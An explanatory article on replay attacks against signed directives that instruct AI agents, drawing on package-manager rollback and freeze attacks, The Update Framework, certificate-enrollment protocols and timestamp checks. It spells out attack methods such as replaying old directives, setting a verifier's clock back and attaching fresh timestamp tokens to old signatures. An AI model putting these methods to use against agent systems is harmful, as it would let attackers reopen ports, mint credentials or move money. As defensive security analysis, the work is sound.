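| Tuesday 3 March, 08:00 | The administrator signs the directive to open the port | Closed |
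| Tuesday 3 March, 08:05 | The verifier accepts the directive and the agent opens the port | Open |
| Tuesday 3 March, 10:30 | The contractor finishes, and the agent closes the port on the strength of a separate signed directive | Closed |
| Friday 6 March, 02:00 | An attacker puts a copy of Tuesday's opening directive into the queue, the verifier accepts it, and the agent opens the port | Open |

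Opening the port is idempotent, so replaying the directive at 09:00 on Tuesday, when the port was already open, would have had no effect. On Friday the replay undoes the closure, which is the *g* in the formula. The port then stays open, because the agent has already carried out the closing directive and no maintenance is under way whose end would prompt someone to close it.

The attacker can also copy the closing directive and replay it during the next repair to cut the contractor off. With both copies, the attacker can open and close the port at will. In general, an attacker with a collection of old signed directives can replay them in any order and as often as they like. The attacker can't write a new command, but may be able to combine old ones to put the system in a state that no author intended.

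A replay can also restore an unsafe setting that the organisation has since changed. Suppose that in January an engineer signs "Set the minimum TLS version on the payment gateway to 1.0", because some old card terminals can't use anything newer. TLS 1.0 has known weaknesses, so when the company replaces the terminals in June, the engineer raises the minimum to 1.2. In September an attacker replays the January instruction, and the gateway accepts TLS 1.0 connections again. Customers notice nothing, because the gateway still accepts newer versions too.

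Logging settings are another target. Developers often turn on full request logging for an hour to find a fault. An attacker who replays the directive that turned it on makes the system record complete requests again, and those may include more signed directives to copy.

Replaying a relative instruction can do harm even if nothing else has changed since the agent first carried it out. If a service runs on four servers and an operator signs "Add two servers", the agent brings the number to six. One replay raises it to eight, and ten replays raise it to 26 servers, all of which the company pays for.

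The operator could instead sign an absolute instruction, such as "Run six servers", which is idempotent, so accidental retries have no further effect. But a well-timed replay of it can do more harm than a replay of "Add two servers". If the operator later raises the number to 20 for a sale, replaying "Run six servers" would shut down 14 of them at the busiest time of the year, whereas replaying "Add two servers" would only add two. The signer could add a condition, such as "if four servers are running", so that the instruction applies only in the state the signer had in mind.

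### Why nobody notices

On Friday morning the administrator has little reason to suspect an attack. The directive's text is authentic, and its author is allowed to open ports. The log shows a valid signature followed by a completed change, just as it did on Tuesday. In Keyfactor's workflow, the verifier logs a failure when it blocks a directive, but it did not block this one.

An extra execution of a recurring instruction can stand out, as when an agent that should produce one report a night produces 31 in a 30-day month. A one-time change has no schedule to check it against. Organisations change firewall settings whenever a repair or a new service requires it, so a replayed change looks like ordinary work.

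Accountants provide an independent check on duplicate payments by matching bank statements to invoices, and the payer may notice the missing money. An open port causes no error message or immediate loss, and every program that worked before still works, so the first sign of trouble may be an intrusion through that port.

The records contain evidence of the replay, because the signing service logged one signing and the firewall logged two openings. If the signature includes a timestamp, it also shows that the administrator signed the directive three days before the second opening. But someone has to compare these records, and the logs may belong to different teams. Keyfactor recommends monitoring for unusual patterns of signing, which would miss the replay because the attacker did not sign anything. It also presents signed directives as a way to demonstrate that every agent action came from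 a verified, authorised instruction, but an auditor who applied that test to Friday's change would pass it.

### Rollback and freeze attacks on software updates

Software distributors had a similar problem with signed updates. Most Linux computers get software through a *package manager*, a program that downloads and installs it. The packages often come from *mirrors*, which are servers that outside organisations run to host copies of the distributor's files. The distributor signs the files and the mirror only passes them on, so a mirror does not need the signing key.

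In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten package managers for Linux and BSD, a related family of operating systems. They assumed an attacker who could answer a computer's download requests and had old signed files, but had no signing key and knew of no flaws in the latest software. All ten had vulnerabilities that such an attacker could exploit, not just the three that did not check signatures at all.

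In a *rollback attack*, which Cappos and colleagues simply call a replay attack, the attacker supplies an old version of a program that has a known flaw but a valid signature. Code signing alone does not prevent this. Most of the package managers they studied would not replace an installed program with an older version, so against those the attack worked only when a user installed a program for the first time.

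In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending the list of packages that the computer has already received. The computer therefore finds no updates and keeps running the same software as its flaws become public. All ten package managers were vulnerable.

Three of the package managers, APT, APT-RPM and YaST, already signed a dated top-level index of all available packages. None of them checked whether a newly downloaded index was older than the previous one. Cappos and colleagues pointed out that the developers only had to add this comparison. An expiry date in the index would limit freeze attacks. Ulen reported the flaw to the developers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, in *Package managers vulnerable to replay and endless data attacks*, and they later released fixes for APT and two related programs.

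The attack was also practical. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* describes how researchers invented an administrator and a company and rented a server. All five distributions they approached accepted it as an official mirror. Thousands of computers, including some military and government ones, contacted the researchers' mirrors. Distributors checked some mirrors for outdated files, but a malicious mirror could send current files to the distributor and old ones to everyone else. The researchers wrote that the underlying fault was that signed packages are "essentially trusted forever". The same is true of a signed directive without further controls.

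### How The Update Framework responds

Two years later, in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) separated three things that an update system has to authenticate: the content of an update, whether it is current, and whether the files belong together. None of the systems they examined could use signed files to show that information about updates was reasonably current. They responded with The Update Framework, a specification and set of tools that developers can build into their own update systems.

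The framework leaves the software itself alone and signs small files of *metadata* that describe it. There are four main kinds, each with its own keys:

- The *root* file lists the keys that clients should trust for every kind of metadata.
- The *targets* file lists the software on offer, with the size and hash of each item.
- The *snapshot* file lists the current version number of every targets file, so that an attacker cannot mix files from different dates.
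- The *timestamp* file identifies the current snapshot. An automated process signs a new one at frequent intervals.

Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date inside the signed bytes. When a client, the program on the user's computer, looks for updates, it notes the time and updates its copy of the root file. It then downloads the timestamp file and checks it as follows:

1. The client checks the signatures against the keys in the root file.
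2. It compares the version number with that of the last timestamp file it accepted. If the new number is lower, the client rejects the file and reports a possible rollback attack. If the numbers are equal, it discards the new file and stops without an error, because there is nothing new to install.
3. If the number is higher, the client checks the expiry date against the time it noted at the start. If the date has passed, it rejects the file and reports a possible freeze attack.
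4. If the file passes, the client saves it to permanent storage for the next comparison.

The client then checks the snapshot and targets files in a similar way, and finally compares the software's hash with the one in the targets file.

The version number prevents the client from accepting a version older than the one it has, and the expiry date limits how long an attacker can keep it on an outdated one. The Update Framework's *Security* page states the principle behind the dates: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." An attacker can still block all updates, but the client can then recognise that something is wrong.

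Frequent signing requires a key on a networked machine, where it is easier to steal. The framework limits the damage by letting that key confirm which snapshot is current but not approve new software. The keys that can approve software stay offline. Regular re-signing is still a burden. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, calls re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the framework and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow.

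### What carries over to directives

Version numbers work well for directives that replace one another. Suppose the administrator signs the firewall's complete set of rules each time, as version 41 with the port open and version 42 with it closed. After accepting version 42, the verifier rejects Friday's replay of version 41. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021) uses the same method for the built-in software of small devices. Each signed description of an update includes a number that only increases. The number may be the date and time, so publishers don't have to coordinate a counter.

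The method depends on one number covering every change to the firewall. If the administrator signs only the instruction to open the port and then closes it by hand, the latest version is still 41. A verifier that copies the framework's rule exactly will silently discard the replayed version 41. The rule is silent because an update client checks the same server repeatedly and normally receives an equal number. For a one-time directive, an equal number means either an attack or a retry by a legitimate sender, so the verifier should at least record it.

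The comparison also requires a record of the last number. Dimitrov (2022) fixed a problem with this record in go-tuf, a Go implementation of the framework, by making the client load its previously trusted metadata before starting an update. An organisation whose containers disappear after each task has to store the number outside them, as it would a list of accepted directives. A new container that cannot read the number is in the same position as a computer installing a program for the first time, which is when replay worked against most package managers.

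A verifier that tracks only the highest sequence number can wrongly reject payments. A user who has version 42 of a program does not need version 41, but a company that has made payment 42 may still owe payment 41. If two employees sign payments and the later one arrives first, the verifier would reject the earlier one as a rollback, although no agent has carried it out. For independent directives like these, the verifier needs to record each identifier.

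A mistake in the numbering can also block genuine instructions. If a signer typed 4200 instead of 42, the genuine directives that followed would look like rollbacks. Someone who has obtained a key can cause the same problem deliberately by signing metadata with an enormous version number, which The Update Framework's designers call a *fast-forward attack*. Resetting only the verifier's record would make old directives acceptable again. The Update Framework has clients delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files only when the distributor has replaced the keys for them, so the old files fail the signature check. An organisation that resets its numbering for directives would also need to change the signing key at the same time.

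Expiry dates can be used on directives too, but they serve a different purpose there because they cannot reveal that a directive has been withheld. An update client expects a new timestamp file on a regular schedule, so an expired one suggests that somebody is withholding updates. An agent does not expect directives on a schedule, so if an attacker intercepts Tuesday's directive to close port 5432, the port stays open and the agent cannot tell that an instruction is missing. An expiry date on that directive would not help, because the directive never arrives.

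To detect this, an organisation could copy the idea of the timestamp file. Every few minutes, an automated service would sign a short list of the directives currently in force. A verifier would raise an alarm if it stopped receiving the list, and could use the list to detect a missing directive. The list would also let an author withdraw a single directive without revoking a certificate that many others depend on. But verifiers would need to connect to the service regularly, so the organisation would lose the offline checking that makes signed directives attractive for isolated networks.

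## Certificate enrollment: a new credential from an old instruction

Keyfactor also gives certificate enrollment, the procedure for obtaining a certificate, as an example of a one-time directive. Anyone who holds a certificate and its private key can usually log in to other systems under the name in the certificate until it expires, so a replayed enrollment directive can create access that long outlasts the attack.

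Suppose an administrator signs the directive "Enroll a certificate for billing-agent with the internal authority and install it". The agent carries it out in these steps:

1. The agent starts an enrollment client, an ordinary program that generates a new private key and the matching public key.
2. The client writes a *certificate signing request*, which contains the name "billing-agent" and the public key. It signs the request with the new private key and sends it to the certificate authority.
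3. The authority checks that the requester is entitled to the name and returns a certificate for that name and public key.
4. The agent installs the certificate and the private key where the billing software will find them.

An attacker could copy either the directive the administrator signed or the certificate request the client signed. Enrollment protocols have several defences against copied requests, but these do little against a copied directive.

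### A request without a date

Most enrollment software writes certificate requests in a format called PKCS #10. *PKCS #10* (Nystrom and Kaliski, 2000) defines four fields for the signed part: a version number, the requester's name, the public key and a set of attributes, which may be empty. No field is reserved for a time or a nonce. The format also omits the authority's name and the requested validity period, both of which were in an older format for secure email. Nystrom and Kaliski wanted requests to be short because some authorities accepted them on paper.

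The signature on the request shows that the requester held the private key, which prevents anyone from obtaining a certificate for somebody else's public key. A copy of the request still passes this check a year later. It also passes at a different certificate authority, because the request does not name the authority it was meant for.

An authority that relied on this signature alone would respond to a replayed request by issuing a second certificate with a new serial number and new dates. This would rarely help the attacker, because the certificate contains the original public key and is useless without the private key. The replay becomes dangerous if the attacker has also stolen the private key, since the new certificate may be valid after the old one has expired or been revoked.

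### How four protocols handle a repeated request

PKCS #10 defines only the request, so the protocols that deliver it to the authority have to add any protection against replay. Four common ones do this differently:

| Protocol | Who creates the fresh value | Who checks it | What it protects | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEP | The client | The client | The authority's reply | Yes |
| CMP | Each side creates its own | The side that created it, when the other returns it | Any message that answers an earlier one | Optional in the message format |
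| EST | Both sides derive it from their connection | The server | The certificate request itself | Only if the server insists |
| ACME | The server | The server | Each signed message from the client | Yes |

In the Simple Certificate Enrolment Protocol (SCEP), the client includes a 16-byte random number, called a nonce, in its request. The certificate authority copies the nonce into its reply, and the client rejects the reply if the two don't match. Gutmann says in *RFC 8894* that these nonces are meant to prevent replay attacks, but they only show the client that the reply is new. The authority does not contribute a nonce of its own, so it cannot tell from the client's nonce whether a request is new unless it keeps a record of earlier requests.

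SCEP gives the authority other ways to detect an old request. The authority can compare the signing time with its own clock and return a "badTime" error. Gutmann also recommends that the authority give each client a one-time password to include in the request, so that a second request with the same password reveals a security breach. The authority may also refuse a request for a name that already has a valid certificate.

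This last check can block honest clients too. SCEP has no message for the client to confirm that it received its certificate. If the network loses the authority's reply, the authority has a record of a valid certificate that the client never got. Gutmann recommends that the client start again with a new request, but the authority may refuse it as a duplicate until an administrator revokes the lost certificate.

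The Certificate Management Protocol (CMP) allows longer exchanges. The IETF's *RFC 9810* gives each message optional fields for the time, a transaction identifier and two nonces. Each side copies the other's last nonce into its next message, so the authority can tell that a client's second message answers the authority's first. The client's opening request doesn't answer anything, so a replay of it can look new unless the authority keeps a record of earlier requests or checks the time.

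CMP has a later safeguard, in which the client normally confirms that it has accepted the certificate and the authority can revoke a certificate that nobody confirms in time. An attacker who replays the opening request without the client's key cannot sign that confirmation. However, a client may ask in its opening request to skip the confirmation. A replayed copy contains the same option, and if the authority agrees to it, the second certificate stays valid.

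Enrollment over Secure Transport (EST) protects the certificate request itself. The client first opens a TLS connection to the server, and both sides derive a value called *tls-unique* from the connection setup. The client puts this value in the certificate request before signing it, and the server compares it with the value for the current connection, so a request copied to another connection fails. *RFC 7030* (Pritikin, 2013) requires the server to check the value if it is present, but lets the server accept requests without it. Ranganathan (2020) asked in an email to an IETF mailing list, *BRSKI-EST and TLS Unique ID check*, whether the check could work at all with TLS 1.3, which no longer provides tls-unique.

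EST stores the value in an attribute called the challenge password, which was originally meant to hold a password that the certificate's owner could later use to revoke the certificate. Other systems use the same attribute for a password that authenticates the requester. *RFC 7894* (Wallace, 2016) defined separate attributes to remove this ambiguity. A filled-in challenge password doesn't necessarily protect a request from replay, because if the password is reusable, an attacker who copies the request also copies a working password.

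An EST server also has to allow some repeated requests. If it needs more time, for example because an administrator must approve the request, it tells the client how long to wait, and the client then sends the same request again. The server has to keep enough information to recognise the repeat. If the connection has closed in the meantime, a client that uses tls-unique must sign a new request with the new connection's tls-unique value, although it can keep the same key pair.

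*RFC 8555*, by Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, specifies the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), which is widely used to obtain website certificates without human involvement. The server issues a nonce, the client includes it in the signed header of its next message, and the server then marks it as used (http.dev). This is the most direct of the four protections for the certificate authority, because the party that needs to know whether a message is new also chooses and checks the nonce.

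ACME also lets a client recover easily from a rejected nonce. The standard, as quoted in Small Technology Foundation's *Update server to gracefully handle nonce rejection (test with Pebble)*, requires the server to send a new nonce with the error and advises the client to retry with it. A working client can therefore always get a fresh nonce, whatever started it.

### Fresh evidence about the device

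Some authorities also want to know about the device that will use the certificate. The device can send *attestation evidence*, a statement signed by a trusted component inside it. The evidence might show that a security chip holds the private key, or which software the device loaded when it started. An attacker who tampers with the device could then send evidence produced before the tampering.

Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests*, propose a way to prevent this in CMP, EST and a related protocol:

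1. The device asks for a nonce from the authority, or from a registration authority, which checks requests on the authority's behalf.
2. It receives a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, which may come with a time limit. The limit in the draft's examples is 600 seconds.
3. The device generates a key pair, and its trusted component signs evidence that includes the nonce.
4. The device sends the evidence inside its certificate request.
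5. The authority has the evidence verified, checks that the nonce is fresh, and issues the certificate.

A separate service may verify the evidence, so the authority does not read it and must match each nonce to its certificate request by other means. In CMP, both exchanges use the same transaction identifier. In EST, they can share a TLS session, or the server can use a cookie. An authority that doesn't need proof of freshness returns an empty nonce.

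Tschofenig and colleagues published a further revision in October 2026, and the proposal is still a draft. It would give an authority good reason to believe that a device is currently in an approved state, but a device in that state can still be acting on an old instruction.

### Why the authority sees nothing wrong

Suppose the administrator signed the directive for billing-agent in January, and an attacker puts a copy of it in the agent's queue in June. The organisation uses ACME, with every check switched on:

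1. The verifier finds the administrator's signature valid and passes the directive to the agent.
2. The agent starts the enrollment client, which generates a new key pair.
3. The client asks the authority for a nonce and receives one that nobody has used before.
4. The client signs its messages to the authority, each with a fresh nonce, and sends a new certificate request.
5. The authority finds every nonce and signature correct and the client entitled to the name, so it issues a certificate.

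The attacker replayed the directive, which the authority never receives. The authority receives the client's request, which is not a replay. The nonces prove that the client wrote it in June.

Enrollment protocols therefore protect against replay of the client's request, but not of the administrator's instruction to the agent. In Burrows and colleagues' logic, the authority can conclude that the client stands by its request now. That is true, because the agent has just told the client to make it, but it does not show that the administrator still wants the certificate.

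Stricter settings in the enrollment protocol would not change this. If an EST server required tls-unique, the client would open a new connection and use that connection's value. If the authority required attestation, the device would request a nonce and produce new evidence. Both checks would pass because a legitimate client carries out the replayed directive, and such a client can meet these requirements whenever it is instructed to.

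An administrator might instead attach a finished certificate request to the directive and tell the agent to submit it. If an attacker replays that directive, the agent sends the old request to the authority a second time. With ACME, the client puts the old request inside a new message with a new nonce, so the nonce check passes. An EST server that required the connection's tls-unique value in the request would reject it, but it would have rejected the first submission too, because the administrator could not have known that value before the connection existed.

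Some controls at the authority can still stop the replay, because they limit how many certificates it issues. If the administrator gave the agent a one-time password for the January enrollment, that password will not work again in June. This control fails if the agent can fetch a new password on demand, or if it can authenticate with its existing certificate, as SCEP allows for renewals. The authority can also refuse to issue a second certificate for the same name while the first is valid, but the organisation must then make an exception whenever it replaces a certificate before it expires.

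An authority could also check the directive if the client sent it with the request. PKCS #10's optional attributes can carry a directive's identifier, and the authority could issue only one certificate for each identifier. Otherwise, the verifier has to detect the repeat before the agent starts the client, which is where Keyfactor puts its timestamp check.

### When the attacker gains access

The value of the extra certificate depends largely on who can get its private key. The most dangerous case is a replay that makes an agent generate a new key in a place the attacker can read. Suppose the attacker replays the directive to an agent on a poorly protected test server. The agent enrolls as billing-agent and saves the private key to a file. The attacker copies the file and can log in as billing-agent from anywhere, without replaying the directive again.

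This works only if the test server can satisfy the authority, for example with a password or an account key that the authority accepts for any name in the company. The authority would refuse if it tied each name to a particular machine, or if it required attestation and recognised only the production server. The attacker must also extract the key, which is very difficult if a security chip generated it and never releases it. But in a container, an attacker who can replace the directive on a mounted volume may also be able to read a key that the agent saves there.

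EST can also expose the key through an option that lets the server generate the key pair and send the private key to the client. Pritikin strongly recommends that clients request extra encryption of the key, but allows the server to send it protected only by the TLS connection. If the replayed directive uses server-side key generation, the server sends the private key to wherever the agent is running, even if the original agent stored its key safely.

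The damage would be greatest if the new certificate could be used to sign directives, because an attacker who could previously only replay old instructions could then sign new ones. This attack requires an agent allowed to enroll signers, an authority whose certificates the verifiers accept for signing, and a private key the attacker can use. Keyfactor's design makes it unlikely, because the signing service keeps the signing keys in a hardware security module. An organisation that lets agents enroll their own signing keys has less protection.

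A replay may also lead the authority to certify the same key again, if the enrollment client reuses its key pair. Gutmann advises clients to generate a new pair for a renewal but permits them to keep the old one, and EST treats a request with the same key as an ordinary renewal. If only the rightful owner has the private key, the attacker gains almost nothing. If the attacker stole it earlier, the new certificate keeps the stolen key useful for longer. Revoking the old certificate does not prevent this, because the new one has a different serial number. An authority can prevent it by keeping a list of compromised keys and refusing to certify them.

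Replay can also restore an identity that the organisation has retired. Suppose a company shuts down an agent called "reports-03" in April and revokes its certificate. In June an attacker replays the directive that first enrolled the agent, and the certificate authority issues a new certificate for the same name. SCEP's check for duplicate names does not prevent this, because it looks for a valid certificate and the company has revoked the only one. In Gutmann's example of a lost reply, revoking the old certificate lets the authority accept the next request.

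The restored certificate is useful to the attacker only if other systems still grant access to its name. If the company also deleted the permissions of "reports-03", authenticating under that name gives the attacker no access. But companies often forget such permissions, and may see little reason to remove them once the certificate is revoked. The attack also needs a machine that can still enroll under the old name. A certificate authority that checks each request against a current list of agents would refuse a request under that name.

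### When the attacker causes an outage

An attacker can interrupt a service without obtaining a private key. The directive for billing-agent ends with "install it", so a replay may overwrite a working certificate and its key. Systems that accept any certificate from the internal authority with the right name will accept the new one, but a bank configured to accept only one particular public key from billing-agent will refuse the connection as soon as the key changes.

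An old directive may also contain outdated details, such as the name of a certificate authority that the company has since replaced. The agent may then install a certificate that newer systems do not trust. If the agent overwrites the private key of a certificate used to encrypt stored files, those files can become permanently unreadable. Backing up the key prevents that loss, and an agent that saves each new certificate under a new file name does not overwrite the old key.

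An attacker can also use up an authority's limit on new certificates. Barnes and colleagues allow for such limits in ACME. If an authority issues at most five certificates a week for one name, an attacker could replay the directive five times and leave none for a legitimate renewal. The service fails only if its current certificate expires before the limit resets, so the attacker has to time the replays for the last few days before expiry, or keep repeating them. An internal authority without a limit would issue unnecessary certificates, which does little harm unless the company pays for each one.

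## Timestamps and expiry

The enrollment directive for billing-agent was five months old when the attacker replayed it. A verifier that compared the signing time with its own clock would have rejected the copy before the agent started. This comparison is the main defence against replay that Keyfactor recommends. It takes little work and stops old copies, but not recent ones. It can also fail if a clock is wrong or if the signing time is in a part of the bundle that an attacker can replace.

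### The acceptance rule

Let *s* be the signing time stated in the directive, and *v* the time on the verifier's clock when the directive arrives. The directive's apparent age is *v* − *s*. The verifier accepts it only if:

−E ≤ v − s ≤ W

Here *W* is the freshness window and *E* is the largest clock error the verifier tolerates.

The apparent age can be negative because the signer and the verifier read different clocks. If the signer's clock is 20 seconds ahead and delivery takes 5 seconds, a new directive arrives with an age of −15 seconds, and a verifier that accepted only positive ages would reject it. The verifier still needs some lower limit, because without one a directive dated a year ahead would pass the check for the whole of that year.

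Agents use the Ratify protocol to prove that a user has authorised them. *Challenges & freshness*, part of its documentation, gives default limits of 300 seconds for a message's apparent age (*W*) and 60 seconds for how far in the future it can be dated (*E*). Messages that appear 50 seconds old or are dated 60 seconds in the future therefore pass, while those that appear 400 seconds old or are dated 200 seconds in the future fail.

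Mitchell (2005), in *Timestamps and authentication protocols*, derives the limits by assuming that any two clocks differ by at most *T* and that delivery takes at most *D*. An honest message then has an apparent age between −*T* and *T* + *D*, so a window shorter than *T* + *D* will sometimes reject honest messages. If clocks differ by up to a minute and delivery takes up to four, the window must be at least five minutes. For an instruction, delivery includes time spent in a queue, which may be far longer than the time it takes to cross the network.

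### Choosing the window

Keyfactor suggests a window of seconds to minutes for interactive sessions, where someone signs a directive just before the agent acts on it. For batch work, it suggests minutes to hours, depending on how long processing normally takes. The check should be strict by default, and an organisation should re-sign a directive that is too old rather than accept it.

Nobody can re-sign anything while the signing service is down, so disaster recovery needs an exception to expiry. In one of its two articles, Keyfactor suggests that an organisation decide in advance whether directives should outlast an outage, and set the validity window accordingly. In the other, it suggests letting people override the expiry check in controlled circumstances, with logging and human authorisation.

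A narrow override is better than a validity window long enough to cover a two-day outage. Such a window keeps every copied directive usable for two days, even in weeks when nothing is wrong, whereas an override adds no risk until someone uses it. But an override that switches off the time check for a whole verifier makes every old directive acceptable at once, including any that an attacker has collected, and the attacker may have caused the outage for that purpose. It would be safer for a person to approve one directive at a time, identified by its hash.

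Batch work has a similar problem. If an operator signs a directive at 17:00 for a job that starts at 02:00, the window must be at least nine hours, and someone who copies the directive at 17:05 can run it at any time that evening. The signer can avoid this by putting the limits in the directive. Microsoft's *Controlling for Clock Skew* describes signed messages that contain a creation time and an expiry time. If the operator also adds a start time, so that the directive is valid only from 01:55 to 02:10, a copy is usable for 15 minutes instead of nine hours. The verifier still needs its own maximum, in case a careless signer chooses an expiry date ten years away.

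A very short window can also cause valid instructions to be rejected. MITRE's *Network Timestamps* warns that rejecting messages by age causes trouble when a network is slower than expected or an adversary slows it down. Under a 30-second window, an attacker who can delay every directive by 31 seconds can stop all work without forging or replaying anything. Ratify nevertheless recommends 30 seconds for financial actions, and 30 to 60 seconds is typical for commands that move physical machines. Ratify allows 600 seconds only for long sessions where somebody would notice a replay.

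### What an attacker can do inside the window

Suppose the finance employee signs the directive to transfer 1728 dollars at 10:00:00, and the window is 300 seconds. The contractor copies the bundle at 10:00:04. The copy remains valid for another 296 seconds, and the contractor can submit it any number of times in that period because the acceptance rule checks only its age. One submission a second would produce 296 extra payments, or 511,488 dollars. Ten a second would produce ten times as much, if the agents could process them that fast and the account held enough money. If the verifier's clock were a minute slow, the contractor would have another 60 seconds.

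Ratify's freshness check stops late replays but not fast ones, so its documentation overstates the protection when it says the check "completely eliminates the replay class of attack". The documentation's example is an eavesdropper who records a message and replays it a week later, which the check does stop. But the same page says that replay within five minutes is acceptable for the actions the protocol is meant for, and that applications needing more protection should attach an identifier to each request and discard duplicates themselves. Tolerating fast replays is reasonable for joining a meeting, one of the protocol's main uses, since joining twice does no harm, but not for payments, where even the recommended 30-second window would leave the contractor 26 seconds.

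Ratify's protocol also shows why a random number does not prevent replay unless the verifier remembers it. The verifier sends the agent 32 random bytes and the current time, and the agent signs both. In a full challenge-response protocol, the verifier would check that it had just issued those bytes and had not yet received them back. Ratify does not require verifiers to store the bytes. A verifier that does not store them cannot tell a replayed message from the original, so only the timestamp limits replay.

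Encryption Consulting, another vendor, is more careful and rates signing as only "partly" effective against the replay of an old directive, even with timestamps and a freshness window.

An attacker can still replay a signed instruction that expires after a few minutes, as long as they act before it expires. Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT in the 1980s, protects each request with an encrypted, timestamped message called an authenticator, which typically lasted five minutes. Its defenders argued that a replay within that time was unlikely, but Bellovin and Merritt (1990) pointed out in *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System* that an intruder would have the attack software ready before capturing a message. In their example, a user logs in, reads a few emails and logs out. The session exposes several valuable credentials, including the one that gives access to the user's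 files, and the authenticators remain valid for minutes after the user has gone. An attacker with access to an AI agent's instruction queue has an easier task, because a simple script can copy each new instruction and resubmit it in well under a second.

### The case for timestamps alone

The argument for using only timestamps is that the alternatives require every verifier to store data. According to Ratify's documentation, storing each challenge would require durable storage on drones, vehicles and other devices that work offline, shared records among groups of verifiers, and extra database work for each check. Mitchell notes that protocols based on timestamps also typically need one message fewer than those in which the recipient first sends a random number. This difference matters more for signed directives, because a sender who has to wait for that number can't sign them in advance.

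A stronger argument is that replaying an idempotent directive does harm only if someone has since changed the same setting, and a short window leaves little time for that. With a one-hour window, the verifier would have rejected Friday's replay of Tuesday's directive to open port 5432, and September's replay of the January directive that allowed TLS 1.0. A window also prevents attackers from replaying directives found in old logs, backups and archives, even if nobody deletes the copies.

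Timestamps also let a verifier reject a directive that first arrives hours after it was signed. A record of accepted directives cannot detect this delay, so a verifier that keeps one still needs a time limit. With a limit, the verifier can also safely delete entries for directives that have expired.

These arguments support relying on timestamps alone for instructions that read data or set a value, provided the window is short. They don't hold for instructions that make payments, add servers or enroll certificates, where even an immediate repeat does damage. A shorter window gives an attacker time for fewer replays of these instructions, but one may be enough.

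### When a clock is wrong

Setting the verifier's clock back makes old directives acceptable again. Suppose the attacker sets it back by two days and 18 hours before replaying Tuesday's port directive. At 02:00 on Friday, the clock reads 08:00 on Tuesday, which is when the administrator signed the directive. The directive then appears to have just been signed, so even a one-second window would not exclude it. The verifier's log may also date the second opening of the port to Tuesday, which would make the attack harder to reconstruct.

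Bellovin and Merritt described this weakness in Kerberos. Many computers at the time set their clocks using protocols that did not authenticate the source, so an attacker could set them wrong without much difficulty. An attacker could also build a low-powered transmitter to drown out the official radio time signal. Some newer protocols authenticate the time server, but that does not help if the attacker controls the machine the software runs on. NCC Group's *Time as an Attack Surface* warns that software in containers and virtual machines gets the time from the layers below it. An attacker who has compromised those layers may be able to swap the directive file and change the clock as well.

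A clock can also drift without any attack, especially on the isolated networks where offline checking is most useful. If an agent's machine loses three seconds a day and has had no contact with a time server for 30 days, its clock is 90 seconds slow. With a 300-second window, the agent accepts directives up to 390 seconds old. If it tolerates timestamps up to 60 seconds ahead of its clock, it also rejects new directives that arrive less than 30 seconds after signing.

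Mitchell observes that the clocks do not have to be correct. They only have to agree, and never go backwards. He proposes that each device keep a separate time for security purposes, equal to its ordinary clock plus an offset:

1. If someone moves the ordinary clock back, the device increases the offset by the same amount, so the security time does not fall.
2. If an authenticated message arrives with a timestamp later than the security time, the device increases the offset to catch up.
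3. The device accepts a message only if its timestamp is not too far behind the security time.

Under this scheme, setting the clock back would not make Tuesday's directive acceptable on Friday. But an organisation that runs agents in short-lived containers would have to store the offset outside them. The scheme also allows one wrong clock to disrupt a whole network. If a device's clock jumps years ahead, every recipient of its messages moves its own time forward too, and then rejects legitimate messages as old. Mitchell suggests limiting the size of each adjustment, but a malicious device could get round the limit with many small steps. He also suggests a more robust remedy, in which the recipient asks a trusted time server before making a large adjustment.

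A fast clock at the signer causes a different problem, which Li Gong described in 1992. Mitchell calls it the *postdated message* or *suppress-replay* attack. Suppose the signing service's clock is two hours fast, the window is 300 seconds and the tolerance is 60:

| Real time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | The administrator signs a directive to open a port, and the service dates it 10:00 |
| 08:01 | The verifier rejects the directive because its date is too far ahead, and an attacker keeps a copy |
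| 08:30 | The administrator finds the fault, corrects the clock and signs a new directive, and the agent opens the port |
| 09:30 | The work is finished, and the agent closes the port |
| 10:00 | The attacker submits the first directive, which now appears to be new, and the agent opens the port again |

Correcting the clock did not change the timestamp in the directive that the service had already signed, so the verifier would still accept that directive from 09:59 to 10:05. The lower limit in the acceptance rule delayed the attack but did not prevent it. Without that limit, the attacker could have used the copy as early as 08:00.

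Mitchell thinks the attack is "very difficult indeed" to deal with, though unlikely to matter when two parties are only agreeing on a key at the start of a session. Directives are more exposed because the message itself causes the action. A verifier could permanently refuse directives it has rejected as postdated, but it would have to store a list of them. The signing service could also take the time from an outside authority, but this works only if the time goes in the right place.

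### Where the time has to be

A signed instruction can contain a time either inside the bytes that the signer signs or attached afterwards. Keyfactor says in one article that the signing service puts a trusted timestamp in the signed payload. In the other, it refers to RFC 3161, the internet standard for trusted timestamps, whose usual method for signatures attaches the time afterwards.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (RFC 3161; Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes how a *time-stamping authority* works. The requester computes a hash of the data and sends it to the authority. The authority adds the current time and a serial number, signs the result, and returns it as a *token*. The authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its type and length, and it does not name the requester in the token. The token proves that the data existed before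 the stated time.

When the data is a signature, the token proves that the signature is at least a certain age. Let *t* be the time in the token. The signer must have signed before then, so *s* ≤ *t*, and therefore:

v − s ≥ v − t

A timestamp token issued for an existing signature shows only the signature's minimum age. If the token is one minute old, the signature is at least that old, but it could be a year old. A freshness check needs a maximum age, which the token doesn't provide.

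An attacker can exploit this by giving an old signature a new token:

1. On Friday, the attacker takes Tuesday's directive and computes a hash of its signature.
2. The attacker sends the hash to a time-stamping authority that the verifier trusts, and receives a token with Friday's date.
3. The attacker replaces the old token in the bundle with the new one.
4. The verifier finds that the administrator's signature is valid, the token is genuine and matches the signature, and the token is a few seconds old. If it measures age from the token, it accepts the directive.

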